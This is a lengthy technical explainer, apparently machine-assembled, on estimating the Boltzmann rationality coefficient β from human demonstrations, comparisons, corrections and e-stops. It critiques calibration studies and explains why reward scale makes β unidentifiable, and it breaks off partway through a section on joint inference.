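# Estimating the Boltzmann rationality coefficient from real human data

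## What the rationality coefficient measures

The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly a person's choices follow reward in the Boltzmann model of human choice. Reward is a numerical score of how good each outcome is to that person. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. Some researchers call β the inverse temperature, a term from physics.

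The Boltzmann model matters in machine learning because engineers often cannot write down what they want a robot or a language model to do, so they estimate it from how people behave. Estimating a person's reward function from their feedback is called reward inference. Any such method needs an assumption about how often people choose something other than what they want. The earliest work assumed that people acted optimally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how the field soon dropped that assumption, as several groups with different motives adopted the same alternative, in which people are exponentially more likely to choose better options.

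### The choice formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put the model in a general form. For a person with reward function r who picks option c from a choice set C:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over every option c′ in C

The left side is the probability that the person picks c. The choice set C holds the options the person is assumed to have chosen from, whether or not anyone showed them a list. The grounding function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward function scores trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and some options, such as pushing a robot's arm or pressing its off button, are not trajectories. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

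For any two options, the denominators cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β × reward gap), where the reward gap is the difference between their rewards. The log-odds of choosing the better option over the other are therefore β times the gap. With a gap of 1, a person picks the better of two options about 62% of the time if β = 0.5, about 73% if β = 1, and about 99% if β = 5. The table adds two cases, one with a much smaller gap and one with a larger choice set, and gives the probability of picking the best option in each.

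| β | Two options, gap 1 | Two options, gap 0.1 | Ten options, one better than the rest by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 23% |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 94% |

β is therefore not an error rate. Someone with β = 5 almost never errs when the gap is 1 and errs more than a third of the time when it is 0.1. Someone with β = 1 is right in most two-way choices and wrong in most ten-way choices, because nine mediocre options together outweigh one good one.

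*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives another reading of the same formula, taken from random utility theory. Suppose the person perceives β times the reward of each option plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the largest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those above. Dividing by β shows that 1/β is the size of the noise in units of reward. The standard deviation of a standard Gumbel draw is about 1.28, so at β = 1 the person misjudges each option by about 1.28 units of reward, and at β = 5 by about a quarter of a unit.

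### Comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and e-stops

Jeon and colleagues' central point was that many kinds of feedback fit this one formula once the choice set and the grounding are settled. Comparisons are the simplest case. The person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks one, so the choice set has two members and needs no translation:

P(A) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

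Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It is also the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences between answers.

A demonstration, in which the person performs the task, has an implicit choice set. Jeon and colleagues take it to be every trajectory the person could have produced, and weight each by its total reward. Ghosal and colleagues object that this makes little sense where chance plays a part: a driver on ice cannot select a whole trajectory in advance. They treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, one at each state s:

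P(demonstration) = product over the steps of exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, meaning the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. Researchers calculate that later reward differently. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, assumes that the person acts optimally from the next step on. Ghosal and colleagues instead use a "soft" value, which assumes that the person keeps choosing noisily and adds a bonus for the entropy (the spread) of those later choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives a version from axioms in which the bonus is the entropy divided by β. With that bonus, in an environment without chance or discounting, the step-by-step product exactly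 equals the whole-trajectory formula. Ghosal and colleagues do not divide the entropy by β, so their definition matches Pitis's only at β = 1. A β fitted with one definition of Q is therefore not exactly equivalent to the same β under another.

Corrections leave more room for disagreement about the choice set. Say a robot arm is moving along a planned trajectory and a person pushes it away from a table. For Jeon and colleagues, the choice set is every displacement the person could have applied at that moment, and the grounding bends the rest of the planned trajectory smoothly through the new point while keeping both ends fixed. The probability of a push then depends on the reward of the bent trajectory relative to the rewards of all the trajectories that other pushes would have produced. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models a correction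 more simply, as a two-way choice between the corrected trajectory and the robot's original one. Jeon and colleagues also describe this variant, which they call "improvement". β means something different in each model. A person who reliably nudges the robot towards something a little better, but never finds the best push, would have a high β in the two-way model and a much lower one in the full model.

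Researchers have modeled the e-stop, in which the person halts the robot, in at least three ways. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the person can do nothing, which corresponds to the robot's full planned trajectory, or switch the robot off, which corresponds to the trajectory so far followed by standing still until time runs out. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person can see the whole plan and picks a stopping time, so a plan of T steps offers T + 1 options, each scored by the reward collected up to that point. Baur and colleagues don't use β for stops. In their simulations, the chance of a halt at each step rises with the value the robot has recently lost by acting suboptimally, and a separate parameter sets how unforgiving the person is.

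### Units, scale and notation

The exponent in the formula has to be a pure number, so β has units of one over reward. If the reward is in dollars and β is 1 per dollar, then the same person has a β of 0.01 per cent. Nothing about their behaviour has changed. β = 1 means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the reward. Pitis is blunt about this, calling any claim about the "right" temperature vacuous without a fixed reward scale. (It follows that choices alone reveal only the product of β and the scale, a difficulty for anyone estimating β when the reward is unknown.)

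Published values of β depend on quite different reward scales. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, a simulated person moves across a grid of tiles in four colours. Each colour has its own reward, and the four rewards form a vector of length 1, so the rewards of two colours can differ by at most about 1.41. If two paths differ in a single tile, β = 1 then implies that the person picks the better path at most 80% of the time. This fairly strong claim about people comes entirely from normalising the reward vector to length 1.

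Baur and colleagues use β = 5 for simulated comparisons and Ghosal and colleagues use β = 1, but comparing these values doesn't show which study assumed the more careful person. Baur and colleagues divide each trajectory segment's reward by its number of steps before applying the formula, while Ghosal and colleagues use total reward. Baur and colleagues' segments have 10 steps in grid worlds and 32 elsewhere, so their β of 5 is equivalent to a β on total reward of 0.5 in grid worlds and about 0.16 elsewhere.

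Inconsistent notation can also cause confusion. Ghosal and colleagues note that some authors write α for β, and that some use the inverse, 1/β. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), which concerns a recommendation algorithm and not a model of people, uses the inverse convention and divides the reward by β, so a small β means the output follows reward closely. *Preference Transformer* (2023), a method for learning rewards from human comparisons, calls β a "rationality constant (or temperature)" in a footnote, but β there behaves like an inverse temperature, since choices become deterministic as it goes to infinity. RLHF papers also use β for the weight of a penalty that keeps a trained language model close to its starting point. The quickest check on an unfamiliar paper is to see what happens when β is very large. If choices become deterministic, β is the coefficient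 in the formula above.

### The maximum-entropy justification

Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to explain why mistakes should follow an exponential rather than some other curve. They begin from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would have that average. Under the principle, the observer should pick the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes the least further information.

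The Boltzmann formula follows from maximising the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1 and the expected reward being the best reward minus ε. With a multiplier β for the reward constraint, setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives the formula in log form, log p(c) = β · r(c) + a constant. Expected reward always rises with β unless all the options are equally good, so each ε has exactly one β. The coefficient β is infinite for a person who never falls short of the best reward, zero for one who falls short by as much as random choice would, and negative for one who does worse than random.

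With two options and a gap of 1, a β of 0.5 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.38, a β of 1 to 0.27, and a β of 5 to less than 0.01. These values change with the choice set. With the ten options in the table, an average shortfall of 0.27 requires a β of about 3.2. Two people with the same average shortfall can therefore have quite different coefficients because one of them had more ways to go wrong. This matters when comparing a β for demonstrations with a β for comparisons.

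The argument explains why the exponential is a sensible default for an observer who knows only an average, but it is not evidence that people's errors have that shape. Pitis derives the same formula from axioms requiring that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their values and that better actions be more likely. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, and only an exponential turns sums of value differences into products of odds. But the proof needs at least three options. With only two, as in every comparison, many other curves also satisfy the axioms. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people, and he points out that no set of axioms determines the value of β, which has to come from data or convention.

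### Customary values

The value of β has mostly come from convention. Ghosal and colleagues found that some earlier papers leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. One of these is the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which trained game-playing and simulated-robot agents from human comparisons and became a model for RLHF. Other papers choose one constant, often by rule of thumb, and apply it to every kind of feedback. The formalism does not require a single constant, since Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining several kinds of feedback has a separate β for each.

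According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness in another way, by assuming that people follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise. Under that assumption, people give the right answer at most 95% of the time, however large the reward gap, whereas under the plain formula the error rate approaches zero as the gap grows.

Simulated studies have to choose a β to generate their data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, uses artificial teachers with an adjustable β, who can also be made short-sighted or made to flip some of their answers. *Preference Transformer* includes tests with a scripted teacher who always prefers the segment with more reward, which is equivalent to an infinite β. On some easy tasks, the competing methods did better with this teacher than with real people, and the paper warns that results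 from scripted teachers can mislead. Baur and colleagues set β by hand, without basing any of the values on human data. They used 5 for comparisons, 10 for demonstrations in grid worlds, and 5 for other demonstrations.

When a neural network learns a reward from comparisons alone and can scale its outputs freely, setting β = 1 by default only chooses the unit of reward. It becomes a factual claim about people when something else fixes the scale, such as a rule that reward vectors have length 1 or a prior on how large rewards are. It is also a factual claim when a method fits a single reward function to several people or several kinds of feedback. Rescaling the reward multiplies all their coefficients by the same factor and can't change the ratios between them, so using one β for all of them assumes that everyone is equally reliable at every kind of feedback.

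Ghosal and colleagues argue, with good reason, that β should vary with the kind of feedback and the setting. Demonstrations are harder to give in some tasks and through some interfaces than in others, and answering a comparison may be much easier than performing the task. They add that a wrong default can damage the inferred reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary even from one comparison to the next, depending on how reliable the answer is likely to be. Yet most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards from demonstrations still require the designer to specify β, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a new method for that task and leaves estimating β from the demonstrations to future work.

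## Experiments in which participants are told the reward

Choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward, so estimating β alone requires fixing the reward by some other means. The most direct way is to give participants a reward function to pursue, such as a list of points for stepping on tiles of different colours, and then collect demonstrations, comparisons or e-stops. Ghosal and colleagues call the assigned function a calibration reward. Because the experimenter knows this reward, β is the only unknown in the choice formula.

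### Maximum-likelihood fitting

Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes the participant's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula gives a probability for each choice, and the logarithm of their product is

log L(β) = Σᵢ [β · r(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′))]

where cᵢ is the option the participant picked at the i-th opportunity and the inner sum runs over the options available at that moment. The slope of this curve at any β is the total reward of the participant's picks minus the total that a Boltzmann chooser with that β would collect on average. The fitted β is the value at which the two totals match. There is never more than one peak, because the curve bends downwards everywhere. How sharply it bends depends on how much the reward varies across the options that such a chooser would pick. Adding up that variance over all the choices and taking one over the square root gives the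 standard error of β.

Fitting β to demonstrations takes an extra step because the "soft" long-run value Q depends on β. The program has to recalculate Q for every candidate β, although it is still searching over a single number.

Suppose a participant answers 20 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 15 right. The fitted β predicts 75% correct answers, or odds of 3 to 1, so β = ln 3, about 1.10. Each comparison adds 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the summed variance, which comes to 3.75, so the standard error is 1/√3.75, about 0.52. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.09 to 2.11, which corresponds to between 52% and 89% correct answers. The interval includes both the customary β of 1 and a β of 2, so 20 answers are too few to rule out either.

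If a participant answers all 20 questions correctly, β has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because every increase in β makes a perfect score more probable. The data still give a lower bound, since someone with a β below about 1.8 would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. To report a single number, the researcher has to cap the range of β or add a prior, and the number then depends partly on that choice.

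The size of the gap matters as much as the number of questions. The table shows what 20 comparisons would reveal about a person whose true β is 1.

| Reward gap | Expected share correct | Approximate standard error of β | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 4.5 | under 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | under 1% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.34 | 18% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.55 | 87% |

When the difference in reward between the two options is tiny, participants choose almost at random, so their answers provide almost no information about β. When the difference is large, participants usually get every question right, which makes the estimate of β infinite. This happens 87% of the time in the last row, so the standard error there means little. The best difference is about 2.4/β, so the experimenter needs a rough idea of β to choose it. Even then, 20 comparisons per person leave a standard error of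 about a third of β, and reducing it to a tenth of β takes about 230.

### The user study by Ghosal and colleagues

Ghosal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Seven people aged 21 to 58 (mean 28) worked on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal tile in the bottom-right corner. The screen showed how many points each colour was worth for every time step spent on it. Reaching the goal within 25 steps earned a 250-point bonus, which the researchers chose so that the best path always ended at the goal but was not always the shortest.

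Each participant worked with five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. They gave all 25 demonstrations first, in blocks of five with the same reward, and then the 25 comparisons, grouped the same way. A message announced each change of reward. Participants could practise as much as they liked beforehand. The session took about 45 minutes.

The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered a circle with the arrow keys while the interface ran at six steps a second, and if they pressed nothing, the circle kept moving in its last direction. A full 25-step demonstration lasted just over four seconds. Participants could study the reward and starting position for as long as they wanted before pressing a key to begin, and the current score was visible throughout.

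In each comparison, participants saw the traces of two paths that the robot had generated, with a count of each path's steps on each colour, and pressed 1 or 2 to choose between them. There was no time limit.

For each participant, the researchers fitted β to the responses for four of the five rewards, then used that β to infer the fifth reward from the participant's responses for it. They held out each reward in turn, which made 35 trials in all. They also inferred each held-out reward with the default β of 1. They measured success by normalised regret, which is the reward a robot would lose by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one, as a fraction of the gap between the best achievable reward and a random policy's.

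They tested three ways of learning the held-out reward: from demonstrations alone, from comparisons alone, and from an active mixture in which the algorithm selected whichever response had the highest expected information gain (the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward). Since every participant gave the same fixed set of responses, this selection apparently took place afterwards, among recorded answers. Two-tailed paired t-tests of fitted against default β gave these p-values:

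| Feedback used to infer the reward | p-value, fitted against default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | 0.0001 |

The fitted β did better for demonstrations and for active selection. For comparisons there was no significant difference, which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to participants answering almost optimally. β for comparisons may still have been much higher than 1, because assuming too low a value raised regret only slightly in the paper's simulations.

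Active selection showed the clearest benefit, probably because β affects both how much weight the algorithm gives a response and which kind of response it requests. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for every kind of response can keep requesting demonstrations from someone who is struggling with the controls. The user study varied both effects together, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from each.

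### How much the study can support

The t-tests treat the 35 trials as independent, but they come from seven people. Someone who struggles with the arrow keys does so in all five trials, and any two of that person's five fits share three of their four calibration rewards. The paper doesn't report how much of the variance in the difference between fitted and default regret lies between people. If it were a quarter, the standard errors would be roughly 1.4 times as large. With degrees of freedom based on seven people, the p-value would then rise from 0.02 to about 0.13 for demonstrations and from 0.0001 to about 0.02 for active selection, so only the active-selection result is fairly robust to this problem.

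The comparison with β = 1 also doesn't show that individual calibration is necessary. Each participant had their own fitted β for each kind of feedback, but a single value for demonstrations, fitted to the other six people, might have worked just as well, and so might a lower constant chosen by hand. The study tested neither alternative, so the comparison shows only that 1 was a poor choice for these demonstrations.

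The 250-point bonus could also distort the estimate of β. With the colour rewards normalised as in the simulations, no step is worth more than one point. If the bonus enters the fit on the same scale, one response that forfeits it can outweigh many good ones. For example, given 19 correct comparisons with a gap of 1 and one wrong comparison with a gap of 250, maximum likelihood gives a β slightly below zero, or exactly zero if the program rules out negative values. A participant who slid past the goal once might get a very low β for demonstrations, however well they followed the colours. The paper doesn't report how the bonus entered the fit or how often participants missed the goal.

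In simulations where the true β is known, Ghosal and colleagues report mean errors in estimating it of 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for e-stops. They conclude that a small amount of calibration feedback is enough. The error for demonstrations is plausible, since each demonstration contains up to 25 choices of action. The error for comparisons is harder to explain, because their stated design uses 20 calibration responses, and for a person with β = 1, even 20 ideally chosen comparisons would leave a standard error of about 0.34. If the reported errors are squared errors, the comparable value is about 0.11, still almost twice 0.06. Lower true values of β or a larger calibration set would explain the discrepancy, but the paper specifies neither the values of β behind these averages nor how it measures the error. It would be unwise to assume that 20 comparisons are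 enough to estimate a real person's β to within 0.06.

The paper and its appendices don't report a fitted coefficient for any participant. They give the results with people only as regrets and p-values, so a reader can't tell whether the typical β for demonstrations was 0.5 or 0.05, how much the seven people differed, or whether the procedure returned finite values for those who answered every comparison correctly.

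### Kitting and steering

Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Estimation of Users’ Expertise Level*, had already fitted β to people with an assigned goal, but their aim was to let a robot recognise when its human partner was a novice and might need help. The task simulated kitting, a factory job that involves collecting components from containers and arranging them on a tray. They recruited 35 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 28 of whom completed all seven tasks. They told participants to use as few actions as possible, so the reward was known to be minus one per action.

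The task had more than four million possible states. A planning program computed the fewest actions needed to finish the task after each available move, then classified the moves as optimal, redundant or mistakes. The choice set consisted of these three categories rather than the individual moves, so β did not depend on how many bad moves were available. This β is therefore different from one fitted to individual moves.

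To avoid infinite estimates, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues restricted β to values between 0.5 and 5 and used a normal prior with mean 2.75 and standard deviation 1. They reasoned that almost everyone had made a mistake or two but nobody had acted at random. In the earlier example of 20 comparisons, this prior would raise the estimate for 15 correct answers from 1.10 to about 1.5 and lower the estimate for 20 correct answers from infinity to about 3.4.

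The β estimates ranked people in almost exactly the reverse order of their total number of actions, with Spearman correlations between −0.93 and −1.0 across the seven tasks. Strong correlations are to be expected here, because both numbers come from the same moves, and each wasted move raises the total and lowers β. The more useful finding is that in nearly all the tasks, 25 moves were enough for the estimates to correlate strongly with the final total. Novices were easier to identify than experts, as one would expect, because a few errors are enough to rule out a high β, while it takes many moves without errors to rule out a low one.

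The kitting study estimated one β per person per task, which is close to the data missing from Ghosal and colleagues' paper. But it presents the estimates as percentile ranks, so the values themselves are unavailable here too. It also doesn't report whether people with a high β on one task had a high β on the others, although data from 28 people doing seven tasks each would have allowed that check.

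*MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti et al., 2022) calibrated people in a driving simulator without using β. Participants watched a car drive towards an orange ball among obstacles and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should be doing at each moment. A path planner and a controller calculated the optimal steering for each of the 16 calibration drives. A neural network trained on 76 people learned to predict the difference between a person's steering and the optimal steering, using a short numerical summary of that person's style. For 42 new participants, *MIND MELD* kept the network fixed and fitted only the summary.

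The summaries correlated with turning the wheel too far or not far enough (r = −0.47) and with responding too late or too early (r = 0.49). Correcting for personal style improved the new participants' steering labels by 37.6%. A car trained on the corrected labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as one trained with DAgger, a standard method that uses people's corrections without adjusting them.

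Ghosal and colleagues cite this study as evidence that calibration can work with people. It supports that claim, because something learned about a person on one set of drives proved useful on another, but it is weaker evidence for calibrating β. Someone who always turns the wheel 20% too far is perfectly predictable, and a system that has learned this can recover the correct angle. A Boltzmann model can only treat the excess as noise, so it would give the person a lower β and put less weight on their actions. The test drive was also similar to the calibration drives, and the experimenters had again chosen its goal.

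Both uses of calibration assume that people stay the same afterwards. Schrum and colleagues expect style to change over a longer period of interaction, and their follow-up work supports this. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) found that feedback from the robot improved people's demonstrations on two dimensions of suboptimality (p < 0.001). A β measured at the start of a session may therefore be too low by the end, at least if the system gives the person feedback.

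### Differences between kinds of feedback

Researchers usually calibrate the coefficient because they expect people to be more reliable at some kinds of feedback than at others. Known-reward experiments provide little evidence for this. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study answered comparisons almost perfectly and found demonstrations hard, but the researchers had designed the interface to have that effect. Everyone also did the demonstrations first, so fatigue or practice with the point system could have affected the comparisons. The study had no condition with slower controls, and it included e-stops only in simulation.

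Even without those problems, near-perfect comparisons would not prove that β is higher for comparisons, because one β can produce both accurate comparisons and clumsy demonstrations. Two whole paths can differ by 5 points, in which case someone with β = 1 picks the better one 99% of the time. Two possible next steps may differ by only half a point in long-run value, and with the same β that person picks the better one 62% of the time. To establish a difference, a researcher has to fit both coefficients on the same reward scale and publish them with their uncertainty. If the β for comparisons rests on 20 answers from one person, its ratio to the β for demonstrations is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, even with ideal questions.

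*RLHF-Blender* (2023) presents a configurable interface for collecting many kinds of feedback and proposes using it to study how these kinds differ across user groups, tasks and phases of training. The results could serve as starting values for β in later work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a set of coefficients for people's demonstrations, comparisons and e-stops under a known reward.

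Recent work has mostly extended the models instead. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines choice sets and groundings for six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* points out that, as β goes to infinity, a demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. This inference would have been badly wrong for people steering a sliding circle at six steps a second.

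Some recent experiments with people have a known reward to score against, and could in principle yield a β. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), 101 people taught a robot, and the researchers measured how far the robot's regret fell over each person's rounds of teaching. This regret depends on the learning algorithm as well as the teacher, so it doesn't convert directly into a β.

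*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected eight people's ratings of simulated robots' movements and compared them with the return (the total reward) that the simulation had assigned to each movement. The participants often gave different ratings to movements with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would not do. This might be noise, which a low β would describe, or the participants might have valued something about the movement that the return leaves out. Only a study that tells people what to value, and checks that they have understood, can distinguish these explanations.

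### From an assigned reward to a person's own goals

A robot that learns what someone wants has to infer that person's own reward function, which nobody has assigned. Ghosal and colleagues' method assumes that an experimenter can "incept" a calibration reward into a person's head, which they acknowledge may be difficult in some settings. Their held-out test shows that a β fitted on four assigned rewards is useful for a fifth assigned reward, but not whether it is useful for a person's own reward.

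Some causes of error should carry over. Controls that slip cause errors whatever the person is trying to do, so a β that mainly reflects the interface should remain roughly right. In the grid study, the interface probably caused much of the difficulty with demonstrations.

Other errors in the calibrated β come from the assigned task. Participants had to look up what each colour was worth and remember it while steering, which people don't need to do with preferences they already hold. This would make the calibrated β too low. But the comparison screen showed the number of steps on each colour, so a careful participant could work out the better path by multiplying. People judging which of two robot movements feels safer have no such count, and they may not have settled on what they want, so the calibrated β would be too high for them.

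An apparent error may also be a disagreement about the task. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues warn that someone with a low estimate in their kitting task may understand the task differently from the planner. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) adds that methods of this sort can label people as novices because they use a different strategy. Clear instructions and practice can reduce this risk when the reward is assigned, but when people act on their own reward, the disagreement is what the robot is supposed to learn about.

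The units of reward pose a harder problem. The β fitted in the grid study has units of one over points, but people's own preferences aren't measured in points. Researchers usually get round this by scaling both the calibration reward vector and the unknown reward vector to length 1, which assumes that the person cares equally strongly about both. Suppose someone has a β of 2 on the calibration reward, but their own preferences among the colours are only half as strong. Their choices will look like those of a person with β = 1 on the normalised scale, so a robot that still uses β = 2 will draw overconfident conclusions from them. If the person instead cares more about their own goals than about the experimenter's points, the robot's conclusions will be too cautious.

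The ratio of the β values for two kinds of feedback avoids this problem, since rescaling the reward leaves the ratio unchanged. If a person's β for comparisons is four times their β for demonstrations under an assigned reward, the factor of four is more likely to hold for their own goals than either value alone. The ratio would still depend on the interface and on whether aids such as the step counts are available in both settings.

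## Estimating the coefficient from demonstrations and corrections when the reward is unknown

A robot that watches someone pursue their own goals has to estimate their reward function and their β from the same choices, and the two appear in the choice formula only as a product. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c and dividing β by c leaves the exponent for each option unchanged, because (β/c) × (c · r) = β · r. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the original and rescaled values give every possible choice the same probability.

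### Multi-step demonstrations

In a demonstration, the long-run value Q also depends on β, which might seem to separate β from the scale of the reward. It doesn't when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1/β, as in the version that Pitis derives. There, Q and the value V of being in a state satisfy two equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), with the sum running over every available action b

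The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the possible next states. The probability of action a in state s is exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

If we replace r with c · r and β with β/c, Q and V both become c times as large. The first equation still holds with these values because every term is multiplied by c. In the second, (β/c) × (c · Q) = β · Q, so the sum doesn't change, but the fraction in front becomes c/β, which makes the right side c times as large, as required. The equations have no other solution, given discounting or a fixed final step. The action probabilities depend on β times the difference between Q and V. This product doesn't change, so every demonstration is as probable as before.

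The same holds if the person acts optimally from the next step on, as Baur and colleagues assume. Ghosal and colleagues' version is an exception because it gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1 whatever β is. Rescaling the reward then changes its size relative to the bonus, which can change the choice probabilities. A program using this definition could return a single best β from demonstrations alone, but only by assuming that one unit of entropy is worth exactly one unit of reward.

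Watching the person in more environments doesn't reveal β either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for identifying a reward shared by two or three experts. These results assume that the weight on the entropy is known. Multiplying the reward and this weight by the same positive factor leaves choices unchanged in every environment and at every discount factor, so if the weight is unknown, no set of environments can determine the scale.

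### What fixes the scale

The most common remedy is to normalise the reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a task by a few features, such as a cup's distance from a table, and restricts the vector of feature weights to length 1. This makes the β values for different candidate rewards comparable.

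Fixing the length of the reward vector does not always determine β. Suppose someone with β = 1 chooses between two options with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, a vector of length 1. The log-odds of picking the first are 0.2. Subtracting 0.7 from both rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but shortens the vector to (0.1, −0.1). Rescaling that to length 1 gives rewards of about 0.71 and −0.71, which produce the same log-odds when β is about 0.14. Both reward vectors have length 1, but their coefficients differ by a factor of about seven.

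Multi-step tasks allow more shifts. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations identify a reward only up to "potential shaping" and changes in states the person never visits. Potential shaping assigns a number to every state, then adds the current state's number to each step's reward and subtracts the next state's expected number. Over a whole path, the expected total of these changes depends only on the starting state, so the person's choices stay the same. Normalising the reward therefore determines β only if the reward model cannot represent such shifts, which is one practical reason to build rewards from a few features.

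A prior over β and the size of the reward also produces an estimate of β, but the data constrain only the product of the two. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the prior determines how that product divides between them, so researchers with different priors might never agree on β. A calibration task avoids this by fixing the units of reward independently. If several people share a reward, their choices reveal the ratios between their coefficients, though not the common scale.

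### Preferences and departures from rationality

Rescaling a reward at least preserves the person's ranking of options. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity that arises when nothing is known about how the person turns preferences into actions. They call this process the planner. It maps a reward function to behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

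Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. Someone who eats salad every day might love salad and choose rationally, or might hate it and reliably choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a learner adopts, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

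The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person has no preferences and simply follows the observed behaviour.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and does it.
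- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment, and always picks the worst action.

For any sensible explanation, another of almost equal length also reverses both the reward and the planner. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The paper also conjectures that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, citing evidence about how complicated human biases are and how much people disagree about what counts as rational.

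The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which cannot come from observing behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and it reduces the possible planners to a single family whose members differ only in β. That family still includes the reversed explanation, as a negative β with a negated reward, because the product of the two is the same. The usual requirement that β be at least zero rules it out. Once the researcher has assumed the model, choices reveal the reward up to scale and the shifts described above, so the impossibility result doesn't show that fitting β is futile.

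A good fit can't prove that a person's departures from maximizing their reward are random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that inference goes wrong when a method assumes noisy rationality but the person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose someone opens a gambling app every evening and wishes they didn't. Fitting a Boltzmann model to this habit would give a high reward for gambling and, because the behaviour is so consistent, a high β as well.

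*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that give each demonstrator a separate β. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it isn't what they should do. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which this error stays above a fixed size, while a bound on their own method's error becomes as small as they like. Their method doesn't use a choice model, but it still needs information about reliability, which someone must supply by declaring in advance how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, with rewards scaled to sum to 1.

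### Joint inference from demonstrations

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, whose kitting study had used a known reward, estimated reward and reliability together in their 2020 paper. Their β is a temperature, the inverse of the coefficient used here, so a high value means an unreliable person. Values below that follow their convention are labelled as temperatures. Their model weights the entropy bonus by the temperature, which is the 1/β weighting above, so the scale ambiguity applies in full.

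In the simulations, a person steers a mobile robot across a map with roads to follow, areas to avoid, slow zones and busy zones. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, one for path length and one for each kind of zone. The first method works from a fixed list of hypotheses, each pairing a vector of weights with a temperature:

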